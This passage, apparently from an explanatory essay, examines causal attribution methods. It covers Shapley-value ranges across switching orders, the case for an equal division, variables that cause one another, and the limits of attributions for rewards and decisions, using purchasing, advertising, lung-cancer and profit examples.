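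In general, no experiment can measure the bounds without a further assumption. The bounds depend on what customers would spend if they did not see the video but still saw whatever search ads it would have led them to, and an experimenter who withholds the video cannot see which ads those are. Weitze proves that the bounds no longer depend on this spending if the average joint effects all have the same sign. Randomising who is eligible to see each ad is then enough to measure them. The news-story experiment does not appear to meet this condition, since its estimated indirect effect is positive and both interactions are negative.

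### The range for the purchasing example

The idea of a range also applies to the firm whose spending rose from 4 to 90. This is only an illustration, because Weitze's quantity is an average over people for two causes that either occur or do not, while the firm has three variables and a spending function that is known exactly. Switching the three variables in all six orders gives the following attributions.

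| Order of switching | Amount | Price | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, price, rate | 1 | 55 | 30 |
| Amount, rate, price | 1 | 82.5 | 2.5 |
| Price, amount, rate | 12 | 44 | 30 |
| Price, rate, amount | 18 | 44 | 24 |
| Rate, amount, price | 1.5 | 82.5 | 2 |
| Rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 |

The amount's share can be anything from 1 to 18, the price's from 44 to 82.5 and the exchange rate's from 2 to 30. A variable gets its lowest share if it switches first and its highest if it switches last. The lowest shares are the figures from start-point derivatives, and the highest are those from end-point derivatives. Neither set adds up to 86, so the variables cannot all be at the same end of their ranges.

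These ranges apply to many more methods than the six rules. By Sun and Sundararajan's theorem on weighted orders, every method that satisfies additivity, conditional nonnegativity and their dummy axiom gives a weighted average of the six rows. All such methods therefore attribute more than half of the increase to the price, though they can rank the other two variables differently. The exchange rate receives a larger share than the amount does in five rows, but a method that puts enough weight on the last row reverses that ranking. The ranges assume a fixed list of variables and two fixed dates, so they leave out the effects of grouping variables or adding an intermediate date.

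### The case for an equal division

A firm dividing a bonus has to choose a single amount from each range. Symmetry is a reason to choose the average that weights all orders equally, as anonymity requires, because nothing in the problem favours one variable over another. With two variables, this average is also the midpoint of each range, so any other choice would be further from one of the ends.

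This argument works only if nothing relevant distinguishes the variables. In the lung cancer case, Luo and colleagues defend an equal division on grounds of symmetry and fairness. For a worker with both exposures, it attributes 51.8% of the disease to smoking, 45.6% to asbestos and 2.7% to background causes. But a court may consider an employer's negligence worse than a worker's smoking. Under a rule designed for that view, smoking's share falls to about 41% and asbestos's rises to about 57%. Across the four rules Luo and colleagues compare, smoking's share ranges from 33% to 62%.

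The workplace rule also assigns asbestos a fifth of the responsibility for cancers that smoking alone would have caused, on the ground that the employer created a dangerous environment. Weitze's No Credit for No Effect would forbid this. A court that adopts the rule is judging conduct as well as dividing an effect, and it cannot work out from the incidence rates how to weigh the two.

### When one variable causes another

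Symmetry is hardest to defend when one variable causes another. Even averaging over both orders then has two versions. For the customer who sees the search ad only because of the video, the averages are 20 dollars for the video and 30 for the search ad if removing the video leaves the search ad in place, but 30 and 20 if it removes the search ad too. Both versions weight the orders equally and differ only in which ad is credited with the video's indirect effect.

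Similarly, suppose that in the purchasing example the firm's larger order itself drove the supplier's price from 1 to 12. The spending formula is the same, so the method still attributes 8.58 to the amount ordered. But if the firm had kept its order at 4, the price would have stayed at 1 and spending would have risen only to 6. With the price rise counted as a consequence of the order, the order adds 56 if it changes before the exchange rate and 84 if it changes afterwards. The averages are 70 for the order and 16 for the exchange rate.

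*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martínez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) builds such consequences into the definition of an attribution. It attributes a change to mechanisms, the ways variables respond to their causes, instead of to the variables' values. If the supplier responds to large orders the same way in both quarters, the pricing mechanism has not changed, so it receives none of the increase, even though the price rose twelvefold. If the supplier had adopted a new price list, the pricing mechanism would receive part of the increase.

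This approach requires information that the spending formula doesn't contain. An analyst has to know an order in which causes come before their effects, and assume that no hidden factor changed between the two periods and influenced both the variables and the outcome. Dividing the joint effects among the mechanisms, which the Shapley value can do, still requires a choice of weights.

### Describing, rewarding and deciding

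How much this matters depends on what the attribution is for. To describe a past change, a firm can use any division that adds up to the total, provided it states the rule. It can also publish the separate and joint effects, which are the same under every rule, so that readers can see how much of the total could have been divided differently.

Rewarding people requires a single division, and an equal one can discourage worthwhile work. Suppose that one manager can raise *x* from 0 to 1, another can do the same for *y*, and profit is *xy*. The manager of *x* needs a reward of at least 0.6 to make the effort, and the manager of *y* needs at least 0.2. The work is worthwhile because the profit of 1 exceeds the total of 0.8 that they need. But an equal split gives the manager of *x* only 0.5, so that manager refuses. Any share for *x* between 0.6 and 0.8 would make both willing to act. The split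 should be unequal because the managers need different rewards for their efforts, and the profit function does not include this difference.

An attribution can be a badly misleading guide to what to change next. In the same example, the method attributes ½ to each variable, but raising *x* alone from (0, 0) adds nothing to profit, and returning *x* alone to 0 from (1, 1) removes the entire 1. In the purchasing example, returning the price to 1 would save 82.5 and returning the amount to 4 would save 18, but doing both would save 84, which is less than the sum of the separate savings, 100.5.

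*Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of figure in the analysis of clinical trials. The first is the effect of a treatment that changes only some steps in the course of a disease. This effect depends on whether the other steps proceed as in treated or untreated patients, and such effects do not add up to the treatment's total effect in either case. The second is a Shapley average. Shapley averages do add up to the total effect, but each one no longer describes a single intervention.

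Weitze therefore advises decision-makers to solve the decision problem directly whenever they can, and points out that wide bounds need not make a decision difficult. In the profit example, the bounds for *x* and *y* are 0 and 1, as far apart as possible, yet a firm that counts both managers' efforts as costs should clearly raise both variables. Sun and Sundararajan likewise designed their method to explain past changes and not to predict, though they think it can suggest where to look. For example, an advertiser who finds a large loss attributed to a limited budget might consider raising the budget. Since the function is known, the advertiser can first use it to calculate the effect of the new budget.
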